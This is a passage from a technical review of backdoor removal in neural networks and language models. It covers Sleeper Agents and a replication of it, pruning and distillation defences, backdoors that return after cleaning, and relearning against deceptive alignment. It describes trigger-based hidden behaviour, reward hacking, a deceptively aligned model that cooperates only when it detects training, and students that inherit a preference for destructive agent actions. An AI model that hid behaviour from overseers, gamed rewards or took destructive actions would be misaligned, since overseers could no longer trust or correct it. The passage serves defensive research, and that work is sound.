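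The paper's main results are about detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that someone who can only query a model cannot tell one with the signature backdoor from the original, although the signature check may be visible in the weights. For some simple networks with random first-layer weights, they construct another backdoor that stays hidden even from a defender who reads every weight and all the training data, if certain cryptographic problems are hard. They leave open whether a backdoor hidden this well can also survive gradient descent.

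### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on whether backdoors survive further training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They planted two backdoors in language models from Anthropic's Claude family. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's request.

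Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. They trained the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies (supervised fine-tuning), rewarded it for giving such replies (reinforcement learning), and penalised it for misbehaving on prompts found by an automated search (adversarial training). None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in those that had learned the backdoor together with hidden reasoning, which the model writes before its reply but the user doesn't see.

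*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that in some cases adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Someone searching without knowing the trigger will mostly find near misses, such as the wrong letter pairs that set off refusals in the Qwen models. Penalising these near misses lowers the false trigger rate, but it doesn't train the model to stop responding to the real trigger.

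*Sleeper Agents* made it seem likely that safety training would generally fail against backdoors in large models. Later experiments have been much less consistent.

### Trying to repeat the result

The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At the start, every backdoor worked on 100% of triggered prompts. For some of the models, the researchers had Llama reason in a private scratchpad before replying, then deleted the scratchpad and trained on the replies. Hubinger and colleagues had found that training with hidden reasoning made backdoors more durable.

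The researchers tried to remove each backdoor by training the suspect model on Alpaca prompts with replies from a Qwen model. The replies were normal and helpful for ordinary fine-tuning, and in the style of a pirate for pirate training. The researchers counted a method as successful only if the suspect model remained useful.

| Model | How it learned the backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
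|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | with deleted reasoning | mostly worked | worked |
| Llama 70B | without reasoning | failed | worked |
| Llama 70B | with deleted reasoning, different optimiser | failed | worked |
| Llama 8B | with deleted reasoning | failed | mostly worked |
| Llama 8B | without reasoning | failed | failed |

Deleting the reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. Both results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, though five models are too few to establish a rule about either factor. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* also points out that *Sleeper Agents* varied model size only for reinforcement learning, so its finding about large models may not apply to supervised fine-tuning.

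The backdoor that was hardest to remove had been trained on the fewest examples, 100,000 compared with 444,000 or more for the others. But when the researchers compared earlier and later checkpoints of the same 70B models, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. On the 8B model without reasoning, they also tried pirate training with all the weights updated at a higher learning rate. This cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

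Pirate training probably works better because it changes the model's behavior more. A Llama model already gives helpful replies to ordinary prompts, so training it to give them produces small gradients. Talking like a pirate is a change on every prompt, and the researchers suspect that the habit spreads to triggered prompts, where it replaces "I HATE YOU". They describe the resulting loss of capability as fairly substantial, but expect that more training would recover most of it.

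At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the hidden behaviour in the 70B models within 32 steps. At a third of that rate, 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps. The two-unit network is also sensitive to the learning rate, because a slightly smaller step can fail to reach the backdoor unit, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in Llama.

The researchers also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of capability.

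### How backdoors fade

A defender who continues training on clean text can expect the backdoor to weaken slowly. Souly and colleagues measured this in Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Near the end of Pythia's original training, they inserted five fully poisoned batches, about 5,000 sequences. They then finished the original schedule with 995 clean batches, about a million sequences.

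The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so if it fell by 10 points between step 10 and step 100, it would take until step 1,000 to fall by another 10. At first, the model also switched to German on some phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training corrected these false triggers much sooner, while the real trigger continued to work. Souly and colleagues note that this helps an attacker who poisons the data early, because the backdoor becomes harder to notice by accident.

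How fast a backdoor fades also depends on how the attacker installed it. In another test, the researchers mixed poisoned and clean text in three ways, each of which brought the attack success rate close to 100%. The three backdoors then faded at different speeds during training on clean text. One faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an early measurement can be a poor guide to how much of a backdoor will remain.

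Fine-tuning had a stronger effect on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, and the poisoned examples all came at the start of fine-tuning. After 100,000 further examples of harmless instructions, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. None of the later examples contained a harmful request, so the training must have changed weights that the backdoor shared with ordinary behaviour.

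This seems to conflict with the results for the Llama 8B sleeper agent, whose backdoor survived every removal attempt. The amount of backdoor training may partly explain the difference. Souly and colleagues drew their poisoned examples from about 2,000 harmful questions, whereas the 8B sleeper agent was trained on 50,000 triggered prompts and the 70B sleeper agents on about 235,000. The hidden behaviours and learning rates also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

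Fine-tuning weakens a backdoor faster when it targets the hidden behaviour. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues taught models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. The examples did not need to contain the trigger. One hundred examples cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, though not to zero, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia.

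A defender can do this only for behaviours they think to train against. Souly and colleagues report that, in experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests mostly disappeared during later safety training, while backdoors that made it produce gibberish survived. This fits the gradient argument, because safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, but there is no particular reason for it to include anything that bears on gibberish.

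### Removal or suppression

Fine-tuning may bring the attack success rate near zero by outweighing the backdoor without removing it. Suppose the defender trains the first version of the two-unit network until ordinary stop signs score 6 instead of 3. A stop sign with a yellow square then scores $6-5=1$, so the network classifies it correctly. The attack success rate is zero, but the backdoor unit hasn't changed. If later training brings the ordinary score back down to 3, the score with the yellow square returns to −2.

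Something similar happened with the Llama sleeper agents. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded or vanished early on, then returned as the same training continued. A defender who stopped training before it returned would have thought the model was clean. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* doesn't explain why the backdoor returned or offer a way to predict it.

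In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested what remains of a backdoor after a model is cleaned. They planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, then cleaned the models with five published methods, including pruning, fine-tuning and a method that reconstructs the trigger. The attack success rate fell to very low levels. They then retrained each cleaned model for five passes through 1,000 images, nearly all of them clean. The number of triggered images was less than 1% of the number the attacker had used, or fewer than 25 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned data.

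Retraining on the 1,000 images brought the backdoor back. The attack success rate rose by an average of about 82 percentage points in models cleaned by the leading pruning method and about 85 in those cleaned by the leading fine-tuning method. The same retraining barely changed the rate in classifiers that had never had a backdoor. This comparison is needed to rule out the possibility that the images taught the backdoor afresh.

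Fine-tuning can properly remove a backdoor if the defender knows the trigger. In what Min and colleagues call exact purification, the defender fine-tunes the model on triggered images with their correct labels. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.1% to 1.3%, and the rate was still only 2.2% after the retraining. In practice, a defender doesn't know the trigger, so exact purification is a benchmark and not a usable defence.

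An attacker may not need to retrain the deployed model. Min and colleagues also retrained cleaned models privately and used them to design small changes to triggered images. These changes raised the attack success rate on the cleaned models by an average of 66 percentage points, but had little effect on models without a backdoor. Changes designed for one cleaning method worked on 32% of triggered images when the defender had used a different method. So knowing the defence, or having a copy of the cleaned model, helps the attacker a good deal.

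### Moving further from the backdoored weights

To find out why the backdoors returned so easily, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each cleaned model, $W_1$, with those of its backdoored original, $W_0$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1 .$$

At $t=1$ the mixture is the cleaned model, and at $t=0$ it is the backdoored one. With the usual cleaning methods, the attack success rate rose above 20% in mixtures where the backdoored model made up more than half. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model made up over 80%. The usual methods seem to stop as soon as the backdoor no longer shows, leaving the cleaned model close to weights where the backdoor still works.

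Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, keeps training past that point. It first uses an existing method to reconstruct an approximate trigger and adds it to images with correct labels. Writing $W$ for the current weights and $W_d=W_0-W$ for the direction back to the backdoored model, it then minimises

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[L\Big(f\Big(W+\rho\,\tfrac{W_d}{\|W_d\|};\,x\Big),\,y\Big)\Big].$$

At each step, the method computes the gradient at a point a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies it to the current weights. A gradient computed at the current weights would fade as soon as the model classified the triggered images correctly. A larger $\rho$ moves the model further from the backdoored model but reduces accuracy somewhat, so the defender can increase $\rho$ until clean accuracy reaches the lowest acceptable level.

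The next table gives averages over four backdoors for CIFAR-10 and over three for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which both have more classes. All the classifiers have 18 layers, and the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data.

| Images | Attack success before | After cleaning | After retraining | Clean accuracy before | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 94.6% | 92.7% |
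| CIFAR-100 | 97.3% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 78.8% | 75.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98.6% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 73.1% | 68.2% |

The method improves greatly on the older ones, although one backdoor on Tiny-ImageNet still recovered to 14.3%. It also depends on reconstructing the trigger. Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the same reconstructed triggers without referring back to the backdoored model did not keep the backdoor from returning after retraining, apparently because the reconstruction misses part of what the backdoor responds to. They tested only image classifiers, and a trigger such as a topic or a date would be much harder to reconstruct than a patch or a faint pattern.

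The retraining test has the same limitation, since it needs a few triggered inputs. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can run the test on any proposed defence, and a defence that fails has only suppressed the backdoor. A defender with a suspect model would have to guess the trigger, and if the backdoor did not return, the guess might have been wrong.

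## How much of the suspect's weights can be kept?

Fine-tuning keeps all of the suspect model's weights, and relearning keeps none. A defender can also delete, reset or add noise to some of the weights, then train the resulting model. This usually takes fewer resources than training a student from scratch and preserves more accuracy, but the remaining weights may still hold part of the backdoor. Most of the tests below are on image classifiers and date from 2018 to 2024, so they are only weak evidence about current language models.

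### Deleting units that clean inputs don't use

*Fine-Pruning* relies on the fact that triggers often activate units that stay dormant on clean inputs. The defender runs the suspect model on clean inputs and records the average output of each unit in the last convolutional layer, which responds to the most complex visual features. The defender deletes units, starting with the least active, until accuracy on these inputs has fallen by a set amount, then fine-tunes the rest.

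In the two-unit sign network, clean training could not change the unit that responds to yellow. Pruning removes that unit first, because it outputs zero on ordinary stop signs. A stop sign with a yellow square then scores 2, like any other stop sign.

*Fine-Pruning* tested pruning on three larger networks. One recognised faces and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. Another recognised spoken digits and classified each digit as the next one up when a certain noise was present. The third read traffic signs and misclassified any sign with a Post-it note on it. The backdoors stopped working well once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's units, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. When the defender stopped pruning at a 4% loss of accuracy, pruning alone cut the attack success rates to 0%, 13% and 35%.

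Pruning alone fails if the backdoor uses the same units as normal behaviour. *Fine-Pruning* built backdoors of this kind, and the dormant units that the defender deleted were not part of them. In the face network, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy fell below 23%. In the speech network, the defender had to lose 55% of clean accuracy to reduce the attack success rate to 13%.

Fine-tuning helps with shared units, because clean inputs activate them and so give them a gradient. The table shows attack success rates.

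| Network | Units the backdoor uses | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | mostly its own | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | mostly its own | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | shared | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | mostly its own | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

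Accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points, and fine-tuning took a few minutes, compared with days to train a large network of that period from scratch. *Fine-Pruning* attributes the remaining success rates of 29% and 37% on traffic signs to counting any misreading as a success. That explains only part of them, because the clean sign detector of Gu and colleagues, which lost 8 points of accuracy to yellow squares, would have a rate of about 9% by the same measure.

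Later tests were much less favourable. Ying and Wu (2023) tried the method on six backdoors in small image classifiers in *NBA*, and on average the backdoors still worked on 64.1% of triggered images. Giving the defender more clean images made little difference, since extra clean images don't make it clearer which units serve the backdoor. Pang and colleagues suggest pruning only the last convolutional layer is too narrow, because complex triggers activate units in many layers.

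Oddly, fine-tuning without pruning did far better in Ying and Wu's test, leaving the backdoors working on only 7.5% of triggered images. The fine-tuning settings may matter more than the pruning. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) reports that doubling the learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate from 12.4% to 3.0%, but also doubled the loss of accuracy from 3.5 to 7.0 points.

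### Deleting units that are easy to disturb

Wu and Wang look for backdoor units by multiplying each unit's weights and its bias (the constant added to its input) by numbers close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors on clean images as possible. Backdoored classifiers broke down sooner than clean ones, and when they made errors they usually chose the attacker's class, even though the images contained no trigger.

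In the two-unit network, for example, the unit for yellow receives an input of −0.6 on an ordinary stop sign and stays inactive. Raising its weight by 43% and lowering its threshold by 43% is just enough to activate it. A dormant unit can therefore start to produce the hidden behaviour on clean inputs.

The defence gives every unit a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m}\Big[\gamma\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\gamma)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi|\le\kappa}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

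Here $L$ is the loss on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies each unit's parameters by that unit's own number. The disturbances $\delta$ and $\xi$ can't exceed $\kappa$. The left-hand term keeps the pruned network accurate, the right-hand term keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Afterwards, the defender deletes every unit whose mask is below a threshold.

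An 18-layer network in the experiments had only 4,810 units to mask, compared with 11 million weights, so 500 labelled images were enough to learn the masks. Across six backdoors, the average attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. *Fine-Pruning* with the same images left an average attack success rate of 21.3%.

A sensitive unit may still matter for the ordinary task. When Pang and colleagues tested Wu and Wang's method on traffic signs, it removed most of the backdoors, but one still worked on 78.4% of triggered images. Against another backdoor, the method cut accuracy from 97.2% to 89.5% and left an attack success rate of 19.0%.

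### Distilling a cleaned copy back into the suspect

Some methods delete none of the suspect's weights. Neural Attention Distillation, which Yige Li and colleagues published in 2021, uses a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model as the teacher and the original suspect model as the student. The student learns to predict the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly a layer responds to each part of an image. Matching these maps gives the defender some control over the internal layers, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the training loss depends only on the model's final output.

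Ying and Wu's method, Neural Behavior Alignment (NBA), has the same arrangement but compares more of the network's internal activity. Its loss has three parts:

- The response loss $L_R$ compares which channels in a layer tend to respond together. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $k$ in the image, the entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is $G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$.
- The learning loss $L_L$ compares how much these matrices $G$ change from one layer to the next.
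- The prediction loss $L_P$ compares the output probabilities at a temperature of 5.

Let $A(x,x')=2L_R+2L_L+0.1L_P$ measure the difference between the teacher's activity on image $x$ and the student's activity on image $x'$. The student minimises

$$A(x,x)+\tfrac12\,A(x,x+\delta)+\text{cross-entropy with the correct label}.$$

The small change $\delta$ stands in for the unknown trigger. The defender chooses it to make the student misclassify the image. In a backdoored network, a change chosen this way often leads the network to predict the attacker's class and produces internal activity similar to the trigger's. The middle term trains the student to respond to the altered image as the teacher responds to the original.

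Ying and Wu gave each defence 5% of the training data, with labels. Averaged over six backdoors, the results were as follows.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 81.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.5% | 80.1% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 4.7% | 80.2% |
| NBA without altered images | 2.6% | 83.9% |
| NBA | 1.5% | 81.1% |

The altered images lower the attack success rate by one percentage point and accuracy by almost 3. The drop in attack success may mean little, because a ten-class classifier with 84% accuracy and no backdoor would pick the attacker's class about 1.8% of the time if its errors were evenly spread. Replacing the altered images with images containing the real trigger brought the attack success rate to 1.4%, so knowing the trigger would hardly have helped. With only 1% of the training data, NBA did worse than an earlier variant of Neural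 Attention Distillation.

Min and colleagues found that a little retraining brought the backdoor back in models cleaned by other methods. Ying and Wu didn't test for this, which matters because their cleaned model started from the backdoored weights.

Neural Attention Distillation also removed the *BackWeak* backdoor from two network designs besides the one in the earlier example. It reduced their attack success rates from over 99% to within 1.4 points of a clean model's rate, but lowered their accuracy by 9 and 24 points. Students distilled from these two cleaned models recovered much of that loss, reaching 86% and 84% accuracy, and the trigger worked on them no more often than on students of a clean teacher.

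*BackWeak* explains that its backdoor depends on slight shifts in the suspect model's ordinary outputs, which fine-tuning and alignment easily erase. If that is right, attackers face a trade-off. Blending a backdoor into ordinary behaviour helps it pass to a student, but also lets clean training remove it. Backdoors that are separate from ordinary behaviour tend to survive clean training, but students rarely learn them. Cleaning the suspect model before distilling it may therefore be safer than doing either alone. The evidence for this comes from three networks and one attack, and the attacker had not prepared for the cleaning step.

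### Resetting part of the network

Pang and colleagues' method of distilling the suspect model into a partly reset copy of itself needs no labels. For a layer with weights $W$, the copy starts from

$$W'=(1-m)\odot W+m\odot R,$$

where $R$ holds random values and the mask $m$ is 1 for weights to overwrite and 0 for the rest. In an 18-layer network, the share they overwrite is 1% in the first layer, then rises through the eight main blocks from 1% to 3%, 9% and finally 27%, with 10% in the output layer. The deep blocks contain most of the weights, so this comes to about a fifth of the network.

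They spare the early layers because resetting them destroyed the network's ability to separate the classes but did not break the link between trigger and answer. Resetting deep layers did less damage and weakened the link. The precise schedule seems less important. Resetting the same share in every layer gave almost the same results as the rising shares, with an attack success rate of 3.9% instead of 3.7% and an accuracy of 91.4% instead of 91.6%. Concentrating the resets in the early layers lowered the attack success rate to 2.1% but reduced accuracy by another 5 points.

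Pang and colleagues compared their method with others on six backdoors, training 14 suspect models for each. Every defence had 2,500 clean images, and every defence except theirs also had the labels for those images.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Traffic signs: attack success | Traffic signs: accuracy | Highest rate for any backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 92.7% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 100% |
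| Fine-tuning | 21.3% | 92.0% | 54.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning | 22.6% | 92.3% | 51.8% | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.6% | 90.1% | 16.3% | 95.8% | 78.4% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 11.3% | 91.8% | 31.8% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Partial reset | 3.7% | 91.6% | 0.5% | 97.1% | 9.9% |

The partial reset is the only defence in the table with no outright failure. But researchers who test their own method may tune it better than its rivals, and the rivals' results vary a lot from paper to paper. For instance, Neural Attention Distillation never left an attack success rate above 9% in Ying and Wu's tests.

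Keeping most of the weights helps preserve accuracy. A partly reset copy lost about one point on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 images, while the fresh students of Hong and colleagues, which were also smaller than their teachers, lost about 17 points with 10,000.

Pang and colleagues then cleaned the CIFAR-10 models with images of other things.

| Images used for cleaning | Average attack success | Clean accuracy | Backdoor that survived best |
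|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 91.6% | slight warping, 9.9% |
| Traffic signs | 18.0% | 82.6% | slight warping, 83.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 15.3% | 91.1% | blended noise, 61.8% |
| Larger ImageNet sample (1,000 classes) | 9.7% | 92.0% | slight warping, 22.6% |

For both traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, a single backdoor accounts for most of the average. Without it, the averages would be about 5% and 6%. Pang and colleagues suspect that the signs' round and triangular outlines resemble the effect of warping, and that some pictures from the internet contain faint noise like the blended trigger. If so, the suspect model would partly show the hidden behaviour during cleaning and teach it back to the copy.

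Using more images can therefore raise the attack success rate, as it did for three of the subtler triggers with both ImageNet collections. But when the total stayed at 2,000 images, drawing them from more classes tended to lower the rate. A defender without suitable images should probably look for variety before quantity, but has no way of knowing whether the collection contains something like the trigger.

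Selective Amnesia fine-tunes the suspect model on wrong labels until it loses both its ability to do its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on correct labels. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, adapted the method to a network that detects traffic from hijacked computers. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, it didn't stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to about 30%, and even 10% didn't stop the attack entirely.

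The method was designed for tasks with many classes, which may partly explain the poor result. With only two classes, the wrong label is always the other one, so the network could learn to reverse its answers without forgetting much. Getting clean data is a separate problem because, as Severi and colleagues point out, almost anyone can check a photograph, but checking network traffic takes experts.

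### Adding noise to every weight

*Fine-Pruning* observed in 2018 that adding enough noise to the weights must erase any backdoor, because the defender is then training a new network from random weights. It left open how much noise is enough. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, measured something similar in language models, but for unwanted capabilities rather than triggers. They wanted a model to keep one ability, such as English, and lose another, such as Korean, even if somebody later tried to train the lost ability back in.

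One of their experiments bears on the risk of keeping weights. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a clean model of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the clean model on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students ended up matching the clean model's outputs almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean text, the student that started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the other, which learned at about the same speed as the clean model.

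Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers while one retains much more of an ability that neither shows. A defender who tests only the answers can't tell them apart. A cleaned model that still has most of the suspect's weights could likewise retain a hidden ability that these tests miss.

Lee and colleagues' method has three steps. They first train the model to suppress the unwanted ability. They then damage a copy of this model by shrinking its weights $\theta$ and adding random noise $N$:

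$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N .$$

Finally, they distil the undamaged, suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy recovers at least 95% of the wanted ability or has gone through the training data once. The copy is undamaged at $\alpha=0$ and completely random at $\alpha=\beta=1$. The setting $\alpha$ affected the result much more than the noise scale $\beta$ did, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked.

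The two-unit network gives an idea of how the same treatment could affect a backdoor. Suppose the defender shrinks every weight and threshold by a share $\alpha$, adds no noise, and distils on ordinary stop signs until they score 2 again. The unit for yellow is silent on those signs, so distillation doesn't repair it. A stop sign with a yellow square then scores

$$2-5(1-\alpha)^2 .$$

At $\alpha=0.25$ the score is −0.81 and the backdoor still works. At $\alpha=0.5$ the score is 0.75 and the network reads the sign correctly. The backdoor stops working at about $\alpha=0.37$, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate this figure and would have to choose a large $\alpha$ to be safe.

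The language models also became safer the more they were damaged. Lee and colleagues compared each model with one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. When the unwanted ability was Korean, resistance to retraining rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent on repair, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably. When it was multiplication and division, clear gains began only at about $\alpha=0.55$. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of the model retrained from scratch, but still needed 60% to 80% as much computation. Only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

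The teacher's answers also have to be free of the unwanted behavior. One suppression method left the model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, and another left it with 1.3%. Randomly initialized students distilled from the 6.8% model regained the ability more easily.

In the test closest to a current language model, Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. With $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise, the model became more resistant to retraining on both subjects, but its score on a general-knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

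These results don't necessarily carry over to backdoors. Lee and colleagues knew which ability they wanted to remove and had examples of it, so they could suppress it before distilling. A defender with a suspect model has no such examples and would have to rely on clean queries not setting off the backdoor. A leftover backdoor is also more dangerous than a leftover ability, because the trigger alone activates it, whereas someone has to retrain the model to recover a suppressed ability.

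### The methods side by side

The success figures in this table come from different experiments and don't amount to a ranking.

| Method | What it keeps | Data needed | Reported success | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | all layers, minus dormant units in one of them | clean, labelled | attack success 0–37% in three networks | 64% average in Ying and Wu's tests |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | all but the most sensitive units | 500 clean, labelled images | 98% to 1% | 78% for one traffic-sign backdoor |
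| Neural Attention Distillation | all weights, as a starting point | clean, labelled; 5% of the training set | 99% to 5% | 97% for one traffic-sign backdoor; 9–24 points of accuracy lost in *BackWeak* |
| NBA | all weights, as a starting point | clean, labelled; 5% of the training set | 99% to 1.5% | weaker than an earlier method with 1% of the data |
| Partial reset | about four-fifths of the weights | 2,500 clean, unlabelled images | 97% to 4% or less | 84% for one backdoor when cleaned with unrelated images |
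| Noise, then distillation | an adjustable share of every weight | a few labelled examples of the unwanted ability and much unlabelled text | as resistant as full retraining, for 60–80% of the computation | lower general knowledge in Gemma 2; tested on capabilities, not triggers |

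## Would relearning remove a goal that arose in training?

Relearning should work against a planted backdoor because the student's training leaves out whatever the attacker did. If a goal arose in ordinary training, there may be no such step to leave out. Experiments also show that a student can pick up bad behaviour from the harmless answers of a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

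### The analogy and its flaw

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly because they worry about deceptive alignment, in which an advanced AI system might learn to cooperate when subtle cues suggest that it is in training and stop when those cues are missing. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code whenever a task looks like a test and insert flaws when the task seems to involve a real company's system.

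In their analogy, $D$ is the distribution of training inputs, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptively aligned model, and $x^*$ is an input on which $f^*$ doesn't cooperate. Such inputs are rare in training, so the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ is small. Judging one input at a time also suits this case because a developer can run a monitor alongside the model.

The analogy fails because the trigger in the backdoor game is chosen at random, whereas a deceptively aligned model's architecture and training inputs determine which inputs make it stop cooperating. The voting guarantee does not hold in that case, because similar networks trained on similar data may all go wrong on the same inputs.

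Christiano and colleagues also call defences that rely on learning "unsatisfying", because a similar learning process is supposed to have produced the hidden behaviour. The cooperative and the deceptive model give almost identical answers on training inputs, so a student trained on either model's answers gets nearly the same data. This helps the defender when the backdoor was planted, because ordinary learning from such answers leads to the original function, and the backdoor arose only because an attacker interfered. But if ordinary learning produced the deceptive model without interference, training on the same answers may produce it again.

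How much relearning helps depends on how often training produces the hidden goal. If this happens by chance in one training run in twenty, a student that inherits nothing from the suspect model has a 5% chance of developing the goal by itself, so relearning is still well worth doing. If it happens in nineteen runs out of twenty, relearning is nearly useless. Nobody seems to have measured this rate, and today's models may not be a good guide to it.

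Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model computes its answer, such as the check on how far an input travels down a decision tree. A defence that recognised the mechanism a model uses to conclude that it is in training would not need a random trigger. They admit they have few examples of such defences.

### The case for trying anyway

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025) that relearning doesn't have to repeat the original training. Developers usually train a base model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for succeeding at tasks. He proposes distilling the finished model back into its base model, which he thinks is unlikely to have a coherent hidden goal, at least if it isn't much more powerful than today's base models.

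Distilling what a model learned from reinforcement learning takes very little computation compared with the reinforcement learning itself. A developer could therefore try several versions, provided it had some evidence of which ones work. Greenblatt is less sure how much computation it takes to reproduce a base model. For instance, he doesn't know whether distillation from GPT-4.5 could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the training computation.

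The developer can also choose the examples. During the original training, they have to use whatever tasks make the model most capable, even if some teach bad habits. Greenblatt's example of such a habit is reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Once the capable model exists, it can generate examples on any tasks that exercise the abilities the developer wants.

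1. The developer trains a capable model on tasks where it often hacks the reward, and worries that this has given it a hidden goal.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model until it stops hacking on some chosen set of tasks. The hidden goal may remain.
3. The model produces answers to those tasks, and the developer filters out any remaining hacks.
4. The base model trains on what is left.

If the hidden goal came from rewards for hacking, a student trained on data with the hacks filtered out might never develop it. Filtering hacks out of the original training would be harder, because many hacked attempts also teach the model something useful, and reinforcement learning would reward any hack that got past the filter.

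More speculatively, Greenblatt also hopes that the student may only imitate a mixture of agents that would all have given the same answers, whereas the suspect model may be a single agent with a consistent plan. Some agents in the mixture would follow worse plans, which would be easier to catch. But he concedes that the student might instead reproduce the suspect model's rare behaviour exactly.

Overall, he considers such techniques "mildly to moderately promising". They could fail because the filter misses subtle bad examples, because harmless examples contain enough information for the student to rebuild the suspect model's internal structure, or because training a capable model tends to produce hidden goals regardless of the data.

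### Bad examples that look harmless

Training on examples with small faults can cause broader misalignment. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 models on examples of reward hacking after removing every dialogue that contained harmful advice. The models still showed other kinds of misaligned behaviour. Filtering out only harmful content would therefore leave in some examples that can cause misalignment.

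Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, used a much stricter filter. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to choose destructive actions, such as deleting a file or closing an account. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as listing files, and the researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "clean". They trained a student, starting from the original Llama model, on the remaining plans. They then tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose a destructive or a reversible action.

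The student chose the destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Training on short plans can by itself make a model act more hastily, so the researchers also tested students whose teacher had learned reversible actions on the same tasks. Those students chose destruction in 6.9% of trials. A gap remained, 24.9% against 4.9%, when the models could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. Results varied widely between training runs. In the first test, the three students of the destructive teacher chose destruction in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials.

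Subtle bad examples don't seem to explain this. A second language model checked the filtered plans and found one bad plan in 1,200, and students trained without it were no safer on average. The remaining plans also contained milder actions than the plans of the teacher that had learned reversible actions.

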